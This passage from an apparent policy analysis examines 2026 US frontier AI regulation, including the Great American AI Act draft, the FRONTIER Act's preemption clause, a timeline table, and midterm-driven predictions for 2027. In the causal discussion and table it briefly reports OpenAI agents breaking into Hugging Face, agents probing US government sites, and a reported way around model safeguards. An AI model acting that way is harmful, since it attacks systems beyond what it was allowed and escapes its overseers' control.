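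Trump had said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. On October 4, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The choice of an intelligence official fits the year's other measures, which treated AI mainly as a security problem. The Justice Department created its similarly named task force nine days later.

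Whether this amounts to a return of safety policy depends on the measure. The before-and-after comparison counts binding duties on developers, and the federal total barely changed. Commerce imposed one licensing requirement on one company and then lifted it. But the government was more active than it had ever been under Biden if the measure is what happened to models.

### The Great American AI Act

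Two days after Trump signed his June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They offered safety advocates binding federal rules and the industry a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

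The federal duties resembled the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, using almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. But the draft was stricter on enforcement:

- Licensed independent auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to company records, staff and systems. Illinois requires an audit once a year.
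- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that broke a rule for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would gain a basis in statute and $300 million over three years, so a future president could not abolish it by order.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits and the freeze would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would prevent either side from keeping the provision it wanted while the other expired. But AI changes quickly, and states would be unable to respond during those three years if the federal rules proved too weak.

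Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a founder of the super PAC network that opposed Leading the Future, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His objection is strongest for Massachusetts, where senators were about to approve outside tests that go beyond anything in the draft.

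Democrats were divided over the text. Two joined Trahan in releasing it, but the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two technology trade groups supported the text.

The draft is some evidence against the partisan-turnover explanation, because a Republican committee chairman helped write binding frontier rules while his party controlled Washington. But he asked for preemption of state laws in return, much as the White House had in March, and Congress passed neither the rules nor the preemption.

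### Section 9(b) and floor preemption

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each part. The catastrophic-risk rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with company size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's aim as uniform national standards.

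Section 9(b) would have barred "new substantive obligations" under state law, which covers most of what the state frontier laws do. The word "new" might have exempted duties already in force, but Massachusetts could hardly have added its tests every four months.

Trahan's November outline replaced that clause with floor preemption. If the federal audit were annual, Massachusetts could still require its tests every four months, because those tests would protect the public more. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, it would replace California's 15-day deadline. Developers would therefore have a common minimum but would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

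Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was also expanding incident reporting and adding disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her new version and was considering going ahead without Obernolte.

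### Does the sequence show cause?

Most of these changes followed an event that could have prompted them, but nearly all of them have another plausible cause.

| Federal change in 2026 | What had just happened | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| June 2: order on covered frontier models | Anthropic restricted Mythos in April | Sacks left in March |
| June 4: Great American AI Act draft | The same | Industry wanted to override three state frontier bills or laws |
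| June 12: controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon reported a way around the safeguards | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| June 26: limited release of GPT-5.6 | The controls on Anthropic | OpenAI wanted to stay on good terms with the White House |
| July 23: FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11 to 13 | The text grew out of the June draft |
| September 29: voluntary accord | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites | The midterms were five weeks away |
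| November 19: floor preemption | Democrats won Congress | Safety groups had pressed Trahan since June |

The timing and content of the June order together are convincing evidence that Mythos caused it. The timing alone would not be enough, but Trump chose to test models for the one ability that had made Mythos alarming. An order prompted by general unease about AI would probably have covered biological weapons too.

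The events explanation accounts less well for the response to the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company, which is more serious than a disputed flaw in a model's safeguards, so if policymakers were responding to danger, they should have reacted more strongly in July than in June. No comparable federal restriction on OpenAI is known to have followed. The FRONTIER Act came ten days after the attack ended, but Obernolte and Trahan had published most of its ideas seven weeks earlier. OpenAI's own pauses may have made a federal order seem unnecessary. The administration may also act quickly when it sees a threat from foreign users and slowly when the danger comes from the model itself.

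The evidence about what led to the accord is even weaker. OpenAI's disclosures about government sites gave Trump a reason to act, but so did an election in which AI was unpopular. The companies also had a reason to agree, since a voluntary promise might prevent a binding law. All of these reasons could have contributed.

Democratic-led states remained interested in regulating after June, and Illinois, California and the Massachusetts Senate all acted between July and September. If these states had been regulating only because Washington had withdrawn, we would expect their interest to have faded after June. This evidence is only partial because the federal measures were voluntary or temporary, so a state legislator could reasonably have thought that Washington was still leaving a gap.

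### The midterms and what to expect in 2027

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30, their first majority of governorships since 2011. They also gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general enforce the existing state frontier AI laws and would have enforced the June draft.

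In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Anger about electricity bills could explain much of that. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in the year, cited by Hendrix, measured opinion on AI regulation more directly, finding that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

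The new majority has not agreed on how to proceed. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose three chairs include a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

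The **partisan turnover** explanation predicts that the House will pass a frontier bill with floor preemption early in the new Congress, and that Senate Republicans or Trump will block it. The explanation will look much weaker if Democrats control the agenda for two years and never bring such a bill to a vote, because being out of power could no longer account for their inaction.

The industry-pressure explanation instead predicts that Democrats themselves would remove the costly parts or trade them for a stronger ban on state laws. Audits would be a poor test of this prediction. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Broadband Breakfast that large developers already support disclosure and third-party auditing. A power to halt dangerous releases would be a better test. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for it, and Anthropic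 accepts the principle. If Congress passed it over the other developers' objections, industry pressure would have been weaker than it looked in California and New York.

If **events** drive policy, the timing of the next incident will matter more than the arrival of the new Congress. Federal action should increase after serious incidents and slow in quiet months, and Trump might sign a bill after a bad incident. Executive action is a better test than legislation because the midterms did not change who runs the executive branch. Democrats in Congress could respond to an incident with a bill they would have passed anyway. Another order like the one against Anthropic, prompted by a new model, would be fairly strong evidence that events drive policy.

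If the **general retreat** explanation is right, Democrats will talk about AI for a few months, mainly about data centers and Nvidia's chip sales to China, and then let frontier bills die in committee. The polls make that less likely, but voters who want more AI regulation may not care whether Congress addresses catastrophic risk.
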